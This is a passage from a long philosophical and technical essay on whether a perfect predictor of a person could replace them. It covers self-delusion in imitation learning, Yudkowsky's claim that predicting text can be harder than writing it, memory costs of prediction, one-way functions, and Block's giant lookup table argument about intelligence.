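(1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1,

because she opens box 1 whenever it holds the prize and never otherwise. The system opens box 1 half the time wherever the prize is, so for its own choice the calculation should be

(½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½.

Ortega and colleagues call the error self-delusion. To avoid it, a system has to treat its own actions as interventions, meaning changes it made itself that are not evidence about what was already true. It can still learn from the results of those actions. If it opens one box and finds a frog, it knows the prize is in the other.

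The proof that a perfect predictor can replace someone in conversation doesn't apply to this example, because it assumes that the interviewer's replies depend only on the words exchanged so far. Here, the contents of the box depend on where the prize is, which the expert knew but which isn't in the record.

In a second example, the researchers simulated five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knew which machine was best and chose it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. A system then played 20 rounds in the expert's place without knowing which machine was best. In three runs, it treated its past choices as evidence of which machine was best. It found the best machine in one of these runs, but in another it chose the same bad machine in 19 of the 20 rounds, and in the third it mostly played a different bad one. In three further runs,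 it treated its choices as interventions, which are not evidence of which machine is best, and it ended up playing mostly the best machine every time.

Six runs are a small sample, but the probabilities explain the pattern. The expert is six times as likely to choose a machine if it is the best one, so each time the system chooses machine 3, it multiplies by six the odds that machine 3 is best. If the machine then pays nothing, the system divides those odds by three, because the best machine fails to pay 25% of the time and the others 75%. Each losing choice of machine 3 therefore doubles the odds that it is best, and the system becomes more confident in a bad machine as it keeps losing.

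The same thing can happen in text. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says the menu is cheeseburgers, agrees when the customer says it is tacos, and then says it is cheeseburgers again. A system predicting the physicist could go wrong with a sentence such as "I repeated the measurement and got the same value". In her papers, this sentence is strong evidence that the value is right. If the system writes it without having measured anything, and then continues as if she had written it, it will base its next conclusions on a measurement that nobody made.

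Asking the expert what she would have done at each point in the system's own run corrects self-delusion too, much as in DAgger. But according to Ortega and colleagues, DAgger's benefit over ordinary imitation shrinks as the learner's predictions get closer to exact, while self-delusion remains no matter how capable the model is or how much data it has. Recordings alone can't remove self-delusion in general, and Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings without it as an open problem. It becomes negligible if what the system observes reveals what the expert knew, as when a fast-food assistant has the menu and doesn't need to guess what is on it.

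### How much does text leave out?

Corielli (2026), in *Formalizing the Sufficiency Gap*, argues that text often leaves out circumstances that help determine what people write next, such as facts, intentions, institutions and physical surroundings. A predictor given only the text has to average over all the circumstances that could have produced it.

Corielli shows the effect with a source that outputs only 0s and 1s. In one mode it strictly alternates between them, and in the other it picks each one by a fair coin toss. Suppose the text so far alternates, and an ideal predictor assigns a 90% probability to the alternating mode. It then gives the next alternation a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × ½ = 95%. If the source is actually in the coin-toss mode, the true probability is 50%. The predictor's forecast then has an uncertainty of about 0.29 bits, when the real uncertainty is 1 bit. More training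 on such texts would not help, because 95% is already the best estimate that can be made from the text.

Making the system's choices more random doesn't help either, since it would then make more mistakes when the source was alternating. An additional signal of which mode the source is in, such as a document or an instrument reading, does help if the system has learned what the signal means. Corielli proves that such a signal outweighs the misleading text only if its reliability exceeds the predictor's confidence. If the predictor is 90% confident in the wrong mode, a signal that is right 80% of the time lowers that probability to 69%, while one that is right 95% of the time lowers it to 32%.

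The example proves that such gaps can exist, but not how common or large they are in real text. It also considers only the unlucky cases. Across all cases where the text looks like this, the next symbol alternates 95% of the time. A system that drew its own symbols from these probabilities would produce texts with exactly the same distribution as the source's.

Hidden circumstances therefore don't always prevent a predictor from replacing someone. If they affect only what the person says, as sleep affected the replies to invitations, the system can still give the same answers with the same probabilities. Replacing the person does harm when a hidden fact affects both what she does and how things turn out, as the location of the prize did. For an engineer who inspects a bridge before approving it, that fact is the bridge's condition. A system that approved bridges at the same rate without inspecting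 them would approve some of the wrong ones.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this limitation with a camera. A system that predicts what a vault's camera will show can't distinguish a diamond still in the vault from a stolen one if the thief has put a screen with a convincing image of the diamond in front of the lens. A language model's "camera" is the process that collected its training text. Users can ask the model what text would follow a report that a bridge is safe, but they can't make its prediction depend on whether the bridge is actually safe.

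For the argument from prediction to work, the system must give correct probabilities given the record and also receive whatever the person knows that bears on the results of her actions. A system that got the physicist's instrument readings and telephone calls as they came in could meet the second condition, but one with only her published papers usually could not.

### Predictors and agents

Even with all that information, a predictor differs from a system that pursues a goal. Two idealised designs from theoretical computer science make the difference exact. One is the universal predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964, which *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) presents as background to next-token prediction. Solomonoff's method starts with every computer program that could have produced the data so far. It gives each program of L bits a weight of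 2⁻ᴸ, so a program 10 bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. It then predicts what the programs with the most total weight would produce next.

No computer can carry this out in full, because no general method can establish what every program will eventually do. But the method comes with a strong guarantee. If a program of K bits can compute the true probabilities of the source, Solomonoff's mixture gives that source a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, so the mixture's total excess log loss never exceeds about K bits, however long the data continue. If a program of a billion bits could describe the physicist's behaviour, the predictor's total excess loss on her would be at most about a billion bits, and its average excess would shrink towards zero. The guarantee applies only to data that she produces. It doesn't cover how well the predictor would do in her place, and Solomonoff's predictor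 would still open a box at random after watching the expert open them.

Marcus Hutter, one of Ortega's co-authors, turned this predictor into an agent called AIXI in 2000. AIXI gives programs the same weights but uses them to predict how its environment will respond to its actions. At each step it:

1. considers each possible sequence of actions up to some future time, allowing for later choices to depend on what it observes;
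2. predicts the observations and rewards that would follow, using all the programs that fit its experience so far;
3. takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward, and repeats the process after seeing the result.

AIXI's actions are inputs to these programs, not data for them to predict, so it doesn't treat its own choice of box as evidence about the prize. Like the predictor, it would need unlimited computation. It also needs someone to specify the reward.

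Suppose the boxes have a window that a player can look through before choosing. The prize is worth 1 point, and looking loses the player 0.1. The expert never looks because she already knows where the prize is. A perfect predictor of the expert therefore assigns looking a probability of zero, opens a box at random and averages 0.5 points. An agent that understood the rules and wanted points would look first, then open the right box, and get 0.9.

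LeCun described the same combination of prediction and goals in the 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). A model that predicts the result of each action can plan once someone adds an objective and a search for the actions that best meet it. Engineers have planned rocket trajectories this way since the early 1960s.

A predictor can still produce plans if it predicts someone who makes them. Hubinger and colleagues describe a pure predictor as one that makes the best prediction it can each time, without steering events to make later predictions easier. Given the physicist's notes, such a system could write the plan for her next experiment, because she would have written one. If the record of the boxes included days when the expert didn't know where the prize was and looked through the window, the predictor would learn to look through the window on days like those.

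## Can predicting someone be harder than being that person?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), a post about OpenAI's GPT language models, Yudkowsky argued against the common assumption that a system trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. He held that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it, so training would keep rewarding improvements in a model that had already reached human level. If he is right, a perfect predictor of the physicist might need abilities that she doesn't have.

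### Products and prime factors

One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Suppose the physicist writes such a list, always putting the larger prime first. She picks 61 and 53, multiplies them and writes "3,233, 61, 53". By hand this takes four single-digit multiplications and a little addition. A predictor that has seen only "3,233" has to find its prime factors to predict the rest of the line. If it tries dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes, it succeeds on the sixteenth try, with 53.

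The gap widens quickly as the primes get longer. Multiplying two ten-digit primes by the school method takes 100 single-digit multiplications, but factoring the product by trial division can mean trying up to about 455 million primes. For two 300-digit primes, the multiplication takes 90,000 steps, which a computer finishes in a fraction of a second, but the number of primes to try is 298 digits long. Some methods are much faster than trial division, but no publicly known method can factor the product of two random 300-digit primes on ordinary computers in a reasonable time. Yudkowsky accepted that GPT would fail on large primes too.

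The physicist couldn't factor such a number either if a colleague gave it to her. She can write the list because she chose the primes before she worked out the product. A perfect predictor sees the product first, so it needs an ability she lacks. If she had written the primes first, the predictor would only have to multiply them.

A system that merely takes her place doesn't need to factor anything. It can pick two primes, multiply them and write the product before the primes, just as she does. Yudkowsky draws the same contrast with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The first network can choose its primes in advance. Being able to predict a person perfectly is therefore sufficient for replacing her, but not necessary.

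Hashes work the same way. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, and recovering the text from the string is normally infeasible unless there are few enough candidates to try them all. The physicist might publish the hash of a new result so that she can later prove she had it first. Her laptop computes the hash in an instant, but if she then publishes the text, a system predicting it from the hash would have to reverse the function. Real training data probably contains such puzzles. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* points out that the internet surely contains explanations of RSA, an encryption system based on large primes, with worked examples.

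### Events, drafts and errors

Other texts are hard to predict because the writer could learn the facts by observing the world and didn't have to foresee them. The results section of a paper reports what an experiment found, and a news story reports what happened that day.

*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* illustrates this with an example, credited to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which doctors write case histories of a new disease they don't understand. One history describes a bat farmer with a cough, then reports a fever. To write that, the doctor only had to take the patient's temperature. A system predicting the text could guess "fever" because coughs and fevers often go together, but getting the probabilities right across many patients might require a theory of the disease that no doctor has yet.

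The hard part is finding the patterns in the notes that the doctors missed. For everything else, a perfect predictor only has to get the percentages right, as with the invitations.

Yudkowsky also points to text that people worked on for hours or days. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it predicts each token, perhaps 200 steps for GPT-4 by his estimate. The physicist may have spent a week on her opening sentence, discarding a dozen versions and checking that the rest of the argument would follow. Her paper doesn't include those versions, so the predictor has to get to the same sentence without them. Yudkowsky's own example was a rap battle that takes a person an hour to write, and a commenter replied that people can also improvise rap. The difference between the writer's time and the predictor's is real for a carefully written paper, but it varies greatly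 between kinds of text.

A predictor also has to know which mistakes a person will make, even though the person can make them without knowing it. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays a person by working out that person's errors, and who need not be error-prone herself.

In a long reply to the post, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit answered that this depends on the type of error. If the physicist regularly drops a factor of 2 because she uses the wrong formula, the simplest way to predict her answer may be to use the same formula, which takes no more skill than she has. Predicting exactly when she will make a random slip is more like predicting lottery numbers, but a perfect predictor needs to know only how often such slips happen.

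The same distinction applies to Yudkowsky's most extreme case, in which someone makes up a series of nonsense words, the last of which is "mongo". He imagines a mind that gives "mongo" a probability of 20% before hearing it, for a loss of only 2.3 bits. Saying the word takes almost no effort, and he is surely right that predicting it this well would take an extraordinary knowledge of the speaker. But if the choice is random given everything the predictor can observe, even a perfect predictor will give "mongo" a tiny probability. The predictor then lacks information, whereas someone factoring 3,233 has all the information needed and only has to compute the answer.

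### Harder than being human at what level?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky concluded that GPT's training task is harder than being an actual human, and called this "naked mathematical truth". Kulveit objected in the comments that the comparison looks like a type error, because neither task has a difficulty until someone specifies how well it has to be done.

Human brains also make predictions, such as which light-sensitive cells in the retina will fire next. Doing this perfectly would require foreseeing everything a person might look at, which for a physicist includes the results of particle collisions. Kulveit argued that predicting the retina perfectly is therefore as hard as predicting internet text perfectly. Predicting text almost perfectly is clearly harder than predicting the retina well enough to live an ordinary life, but he thought that comparison uninformative.

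At realistic levels he found no ranking. People can live a human life but can't predict internet text as well as GPT-4, which can't live a human life. If one system fails at a task another can do, that shows little about which is more intelligent. A phone can store a random 50,000-digit number, which almost nobody could memorise, but this doesn't make the phone smarter than its owner.

Yudkowsky replied that his claim was that being a human is not enough to solve GPT's task. He said he had not meant to compare perfect performance on the two tasks, and he agreed that text prediction is not harder than the tasks humans evolved to do if both must be done perfectly. He was answering people who thought that a system trained to imitate human text could never need abilities that humans lack. Kulveit agreed that those people were wrong but still thought parts of the post's reasoning were invalid.

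Part of Yudkowsky's claim holds up: text prediction can require more than human ability. We can't conclude from this whether GPT-4, or any other actual model, is more or less capable than a person. The comparison is clearer for the physicist's list, because the difficulty of writing it and the difficulty of predicting it are both fixed. A laptop can write the list with 300-digit primes in a moment, but predicting it perfectly takes more computation than anyone has.

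### A source with two hidden states

Prediction can also take more memory than generation, and a very simple source is enough to show it. The source emits 0s and 1s and is always in one of two hidden states, A or B:

- from A, it emits 1 and stays in A, or emits 1 and moves to B, with equal chance;
- from B, it emits 1 and stays in B, or emits 0 and returns to A, with equal chance.

An observer sees only the digits. After a 0, the source must be in A. Suppose n ones then follow. The source may have stayed in A throughout, or it may have moved to B at any one of the n steps and stayed there. That makes n + 1 possible histories, each with a probability of (½)ⁿ, because every step was a choice between two equally likely options. The source is now in B in n of these n + 1 histories, and from B it emits 0 half the time. So

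P(0 next) = n/(n + 1) × ½ = n / (2(n + 1)).

The chance of a 0 is zero immediately after another 0, then 1/4 after one 1, 1/3 after two and 3/8 after three. It keeps rising towards 1/2 but never reaches it. Each number of ones gives a different probability, so a perfect predictor has to count the ones since the last 0. That count has no upper limit, even though the source itself has only two states, A and B.

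*Equivalence of History and Generator ε-Machines* (Travers and Crutchfield, 2011) gives the general formula for sources of this type and compares them with one that is easy to track. From its home state, that source either emits a 0 and stays, or emits a 1 and moves to a second state, where it always emits another 1 and returns. After seeing a single 0, an observer can always tell which state the source is in by whether the number of 1s since then is even or odd, so two states are enough for the predictor too. The source above is harder to track because a 1 emitted from A doesn't reveal whether the source has moved.

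Because long runs of ones are rare, the extra memory is small on average. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) gives the predictor's average memory as about 2.71 bits, against 1 bit for the two-state source. An imperfect predictor that stopped counting at ten would use even less memory, with an excess loss of less than 0.00002 bits per digit. Nearly all of the perfect predictor's unlimited memory is therefore needed only to remove that small loss.

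The example is one of many. *Optimality and Complexity in Measured Quantum-State Stochastic Processes* (2022) defines a class of processes that a finite machine can generate but that no finite machine can predict if its state must be trackable from its outputs. According to *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020), sources whose hidden state can't be tracked from their outputs typically need infinitely many predictive states.

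Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, present the problem as a chase in which a mouse generates a path and a fox tries to predict it. They compared how much memory each needs when the path is a string of binary digits and each digit depends only on the one before. Suppose a digit differs from the previous one 45% of the time. The fox always has to remember the last digit, which takes 1 bit. The mouse can use less memory by deciding in advance how it will choose its next digit. 90% of the time it decides to toss a fair coin, so it can forget the last digit. Otherwise it decides to repeat the last digit and has to remember it. Its memory then averages about 0.57 bits. This design comes from earlier work, and Ruebeck and colleagues found one that needs even less memory. The mouse can save memory because it knows its own plan, much as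 the physicist knows which primes she picked.

These are differences in memory, not intelligence. A child with a tally counter and the formula could predict the two-state source perfectly, but that wouldn't make the child more intelligent than the source.

### Learning to predict many sources

Predicting a sequence is hardly harder than generating it if chance plays no part and the predictor already knows the source. Shane Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, measures a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A predictor can contain this program. Given the sequence so far, it runs the program for one more digit and returns that digit, so it needs to be only slightly longer than the program. The identical twin Shannon described predicted the subject in much the same way, by being an exact copy.

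Prediction becomes harder when the system has to work out whose words it is predicting. Yudkowsky thought this was most of the difficulty in predicting "mongo", because identifying the speaker precisely enough is much harder than saying the word. A language model has to do this for everyone whose writing is in its training data.

Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least n, minus a constant that doesn't depend on n. A predictor learns a sequence, in his sense, if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes and however much of the sequence it has to see.

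The proof builds a sequence that defeats any given predictor. Each digit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier digits. If the predictor always guesses that the last digit will repeat, for example, the sequence alternates. The predictor is wrong every time, so it never learns the sequence. The program that produces the sequence consists of the predictor plus a short instruction to reverse its guesses. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence barely more complex than itself, and a predictor that succeeds on all sequences up to complexity n can't have a complexity much below n.

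Giving probabilities instead of definite guesses doesn't help, because each digit of the sequence can always be set to whichever one the predictor rates less likely. Solomonoff's universal predictor is an exception to the theorem only because no computer can run it.

The limit is close to exact. Legg describes a predictor whose complexity is n plus a small term that grows like the logarithm of n. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and predicts the next digit using one whose output matches the digits so far. This predictor is powerful, but it only tries every possibility. Complexity in Legg's sense is the length of a program, and a program can be long because it is ingenious or because it contains many facts. The theorem concerns predictors that can learn every sequence up to some complexity, so it doesn't require the predictor of a single person to be more complex than that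 person.

### Cheap predictions

Some predictors are far simpler than what they predict. Legg's example is a sequence that starts with a very long random string and continues with 0s forever. Such a sequence can be arbitrarily complex, but a predictor that always outputs 0 will be right every time once the random string ends. A slightly better predictor can learn any sequence that eventually repeats, by waiting until the repetition starts and then copying it.

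Much of human behaviour can be predicted without repeating the reasoning behind it. If a physicist has cycled to work at eight every weekday for ten years, her neighbour can predict what she will do tomorrow morning without knowing any physics. Her decision to cycle might have involved thinking about traffic, the weather and her health, but the neighbour doesn't need to repeat that thinking. A system could predict most of her day in this way and still be very bad at predicting what her next paper will say.

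Legg also proved that a short predictor is enough for any sequence whose nth digit a program can produce in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once n is large. The predictor tries all programs of up to n bits, running each for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. After 100 digits, a single prediction takes about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps, which is more than any computer could ever finish.

### One-way functions

Cryptography is relevant when the predictor has limited time. Levin's *One Way Functions and Pseudorandom Generators* describes a one-way function as easy to compute but hard to invert on a noticeable fraction of instances. Multiplying large primes is the obvious candidate. Nobody has proved that any function is one-way, though most cryptographers believe that some are.

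If one-way functions exist, an answer can be easy for the person who gives it and almost impossible for anyone else to predict. Goldreich and Levin, in *A Hard-Core Predicate for all One-Way Functions*, showed how to get such an answer from any one-way function. Suppose the physicist picks a secret string of 0s and 1s, then publishes the function's output for it and a random selection of positions in the string. She then counts the 1s in those positions, which takes her a moment, and says whether the number is odd or even. If no other secret gives the same output, the published information fixes her answer. But no fast predictor can do noticeably better than 50–50, just as with the pseudorandom digits that might order her measurements.

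Russell Impagliazzo and Levin proved in 1990 that the connection runs both ways. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) restates their theorem in terms of a fast program that makes random choices and produces an output. An extrapolator sees the output and has to come up with a set of choices that could have produced it, with almost the same probabilities as the real ones. Given "3,233", for instance, it should come up with 61 and 53. With those choices in hand, a predictor can run the program again and read off what comes next. The theorem states that a fast extrapolator exists for every such program if and only if one-way functions do not exist. (The exact version lets the extrapolator succeed at only infinitely many input lengths.)

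One half of the proof shows that one-way functions rule out universal extrapolation. If a one-way function existed, someone could write a program that picks a random input and outputs the function's value. A good extrapolator would recover an input that produces that value, which is what a one-way function is supposed to prevent.

Factoring connects this with Yudkowsky's list. Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues describe earlier work that built pseudorandom generators on the difficulty of factoring, so such generators exist if factoring is as hard as it seems. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) proves that universal extrapolation is infeasible exactly when every fast method sometimes fails to find the length of the shortest program that prints a given random string within a time limit.

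This creates a conflict between perfection and speed in the argument from prediction. The physicist has a laptop and could run a one-way function whenever someone asked her to. On the strong reading, a perfect predictor must be right on those occasions too, but if one-way functions exist, no fast system that sees only her published text can do this. A fast system might still take her place, since it could choose its own secrets and run the function forwards. So a fast system can be unable to satisfy the argument's premises even where the argument's conclusion about performance is true.

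### What training can leave unlearned

These arguments don't establish what a particular language model has learned. Kulveit noted that knowing what would minimise a system's loss tells us very little about what the system will do. Another commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* granted that a perfect text predictor would have to be very smart, but saw no reason to think that existing designs could get that good with realistic sizes and amounts of training data. A reply pointed out that Yudkowsky had argued only against a fixed ceiling on ability. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same limited claim, and adds that it doesn't make language models smarter than humans. A reviewer of Yudkowsky's post noted that its examples show that GPT's training task is prediction, while its title makes a claim about how the trained models work, namely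 that they are predictors.

Suppose developers train a model on a very long list of products of two 300-digit primes, each followed by the larger prime and then the smaller one. A 300-digit number takes about 1,000 bits to specify, so at first the model's loss is about 2,000 bits on each product and 1,000 on each prime, or 4,000 bits per line. The loss on the product is unavoidable because the primes are chosen at random. With enough training, the model might learn to divide. It could then calculate the smaller prime exactly from the product and the larger prime, which would reduce its loss to about 3,000 bits per line. A predictor with unlimited time could reduce the loss to about 2,000 bits by factoring the product. The model could therefore make half of the possible improvement and still be unable to factor any new product.

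## Could a system give every right response without intelligence?

A list that paired every possible conversation with the physicist's next reply could answer any question as she would, without working anything out. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) traces this idea to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who noted in 1956 that a machine with a complete set of stored responses would pass Turing's test but would not be thinking in the usual sense. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block turned their remark into an argument about what intelligence is.

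Block was attacking behaviourism, the view that having a mental state is a matter of how someone behaves or would behave. A standard objection to behaviourism about pain is that a good enough actor could hide real pain completely, or fake pain without feeling any. Clever people can likewise hide their intelligence, but it is hard to see how anyone without intelligence could fake it in answer to every possible question. Behaviourists could therefore still hold that the right behaviour is enough for intelligence.

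Block gave behaviourists the best definition of intelligence he could find, which was the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. The word "capacity" allows for people who are paralysed or who prefer to seem stupid. The definition leaves out Turing's judge because people are easily fooled. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning remarks into questions, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. By "intelligence" Block meant thought or reason, which a slow student has as well as a brilliant one.

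### Block's machine

He then described a machine that fits the definition:

1. Consider every series of sentences that someone could type in an hour. There is a vast number of them, but not an infinite number.
2. A team of programmers picks out those that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, and records them. To keep the replies consistent, the team imagines a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
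3. A judge types a sentence. The machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence.
4. The judge replies. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one, and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is over.

The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge can type, so by the definition it is intelligent. But it only matches text against a list and copies out the next line. Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster" and concluded that the definition is wrong. He held that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a view he called psychologism.

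A small change makes the machine a predictor. For every possible conversation so far, the programmers store the probabilities of the physicist's possible next replies, and the machine picks one at random according to those probabilities. Block suggested that the programmers could use a psychological theory to work out exactly what Aunt Bertha would say. For conversations of up to an hour, this lookup table is a perfect predictor, and if it is fast enough, it performs as well as the physicist does. Block's example doesn't dispute that, but it shows that performing as well as she does isn't enough to establish that the machine thinks as she does.

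Block supports his verdict with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both. He copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, so the two are really playing each other. Nobody who knew this would take his moves as a sign of his own skill. Similarly, if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it and put it there.

If programmers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, Block says, its intelligence would belong to it and not to them, just as ours is our own although our parents produced us. He also doesn't require a machine to think the way people do, and he would count friendly Martians as intelligent even if they processed information quite differently from us. In his view, the table lacks intelligence because its processing is so elementary.

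### The size of the table

With 50,000 possible tokens, the number of strings of 100 tokens is

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each atom could store one string, the table of 100-token strings would fill 10³⁹⁰ universes, though 100 tokens is only about 75 words of English. Even at 17 tokens, there are about as many possible strings as atoms.

There are several ways to shrink the table, but none shrinks it enough. One is to leave out gibberish, which makes up most of these strings. If English carries about one bit per character and a token is about four characters long, there are about 2⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹²⁰ ordinary English strings of 100 tokens. A table limited to these would still be too large, and it would have no response if the judge typed gibberish.

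Block also describes a version of the machine that stores only one reply to each sequence of remarks by the judge. If the judge types half of the 100 tokens, this cuts the number of entries to about 10²³⁵. He suggests limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. Even then, the judge could type more than 10¹⁴⁶ different sequences of 50 words. For an hour-long conversation, Block considers an estimate of 100 sentences, each chosen from 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings.

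Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. The definition was meant to specify what intelligence is, and a case that never occurs can still prove it wrong. Someone who defined a square as a shape with four equal sides would be wrong because of the rhombus, even if nobody had ever drawn one.

Block also speculates that the machine might be physically possible after all, in a region where matter is infinitely divisible and a tape of any length could fit inside a head. Shieber answers that current physics rules this out. According to the holographic principle, the surface area of a region limits how much information the region can hold, however finely its matter divides. But Block's case against the definition doesn't depend on this speculation.

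### Does the growth matter?

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson instead uses the table to respond to critics of AI who have argued that no computer could ever pass the Turing test. He assumes, generously, that two people would exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one was convinced that the other was conscious. A table covering every such exchange is finite, so a program that passes the test exists in the mathematical sense. Anyone who thinks that computers can't pass must therefore argue that they would need too much time or memory.

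The table's memory grows exponentially because each extra token multiplies the number of possible strings by 50,000. A program is efficient, in Aaronson's sense, if the resources it needs grow only polynomially, so that doubling the length of the conversation might multiply the work by four or eight. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence that programs can't do much better than the table, and he adds that mathematicians could not currently prove this limit even if it existed.

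*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021), which comments on his argument, notes that the table just uses enough memory to minimize inference, and concludes that such programs are irrelevant to the philosophy of mind. That conclusion goes too far, because a definition of intelligence that includes the table is wrong no matter how much memory the table wastes.

A compact program that passed the test would have to contain representations of concepts and have some ability to learn and reason, according to critics of John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. They have argued that nobody could otherwise explain how such a small program produces so much behaviour.

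Aaronson finds this interesting but hesitates to endorse it. It seems to imply that a small system could have a mind while a big one with exactly the same behaviour lacks one, just because of their sizes. The oddity disappears if small size is only evidence of a mind. Suppose a woman with an ordinary memory can multiply any two numbers of up to five digits without paper. There are ten billion ordered pairs of such numbers, too many to have memorised, so she must be calculating. We know this because her memory is limited, but that limit isn't what makes it calculation.

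### A minute of conversation

Shieber quantifies this kind of evidence by comparing the Turing test to an interactive proof, a method from computer science in which one party convinces another of something by answering a series of unpredictable questions. Someone without the relevant knowledge might guess one answer correctly, but the chance of guessing every answer correctly shrinks exponentially with the number of questions.

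Suppose a system can handle only half of all possible lines of questioning. If a judge picks k lines at random, the chance that the system handles more than three quarters of them is less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and around 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Passing is therefore strong evidence about how a system would handle questions that nobody asked it. The strong reading of perfect prediction requires this kind of evidence, although Shieber's test, like any finite test, can miss rare failures.

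He then calculates how long a conversation must be before no table could cover it. By a generous estimate, the accessible universe can hold at most 10²⁰⁰ bits. The logarithm of this to base 2 is about 670. At one bit per character, a conversation of 670 characters, or 140 words, has more possible versions than the universe could store, and it takes less than a minute to speak at normal speed. With the holographic limit of about 10¹²⁰ bits, 400 characters are enough. If the generous estimate is too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, about 4,000 characters are still enough.

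Shieber grants Block's logical point, but argues that a system no larger than the universe that keeps passing is almost certainly not a table. He doesn't claim to have shown that such a system is intelligent, because there may be other ways to pass without intelligence.

In practice, the judge's questions must be hard to anticipate. A stored list of responses could do well against a judge who opens with "How are you?" and moves on to the weather, because such questions cover only a tiny part of English. Shieber says a transcript of an impressive conversation should therefore convince only the person who chose the questions, since others can't tell whether the system's designers knew them in advance.

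The system must also work without outside help. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, as Jones did with his grandmasters. The program is too short for a limit on size to exclude it.

### The adding room

In *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Hector Levesque applies the argument to addition, a task we fully understand. A person who can't add sits in a room with a book. People outside pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person passes back the sums.

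In one version, the book has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The person uses the first number to find the chapter and the second to find the section, and finds the sum after using all twenty numbers. Levesque agrees with Searle that someone who memorised this book would still not know how to add. But the book can't exist because it would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, even though the twenty numbers to be added fit on one page.

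Leaving entries out of the book doesn't solve the problem. Levesque estimates that engineers could build a book of at most about 10²⁰ entries, which would contain the answer to a random list only once in 10¹⁸⁰ tries.

Another book does the same job in a few pages. It lists the sums of all 100 pairs of single digits and gives instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. Levesque says that someone who memorises this book has learned to add, even if she has never heard of addition and doesn't realise that the symbols stand for numbers.

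He also considers a compromise in which the person adds the list by repeatedly using a device that stores the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers. In his view, this is still addition, with each "digit" now ten digits long. He concludes that anyone who reliably gets the sums right without outside help has to take the numbers apart, work on the parts and combine the results, and that any general method of doing so deserves the name "addition". He argues that if tricks can't accomplish such a simple task, they must be even less able to produce unrestricted conversation in Chinese.

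The last step is the weakest, because a list of numbers has exactly one correct sum, whereas most remarks have many acceptable replies. ELIZA got by on answering questions with questions, but a program can't add numbers that way. Conversation can therefore be easier to fake than arithmetic, even though it is far more complicated. Predicting one person perfectly leaves fewer acceptable replies. ELIZA's deflections might satisfy a bored judge, but the physicist would be very unlikely to give them when asked about her own work.

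Levesque's example also shows that right answers are little evidence of anything beyond the skill itself. The person with the small book can add, but may not know what a number is.

### Who filled in the table?

Eliezer Yudkowsky responds in the 2008 post *GAZP vs. GLUT* ("GLUT" stands for "giant lookup table") by asking where the table came from. If a voice on a telephone discusses consciousness, we expect to find somebody on the other end, though we don't conclude that the telephone is conscious. Likewise, some process had to work out the entries of a table that talks like a person, even if the table itself has no thoughts.

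Someone could fill in the physicist's table by having every possible conversation with her, or with an exact copy of her, and writing down the replies, much as Shannon proposed for sequences of letters. All the thinking would then happen before the judge typed anything.

Likewise, if a table had held all of Einstein's 1905 replies by January of that year, whoever or whatever filled it in would have discovered special relativity, rather than the table itself.

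Block agrees that the intelligence the table displays is its programmers'. But he adds that a table produced by cosmic accident, with no author, would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as simple. This is a fair point about what the table is, but anyone who found a working table would still have excellent reason to believe it had an author. If each entry could hold either of two replies, only one of them right, the chance of filling just 1,000 entries correctly by accident would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹. Picking out the right table from all the possible ones would require already knowing the answers.

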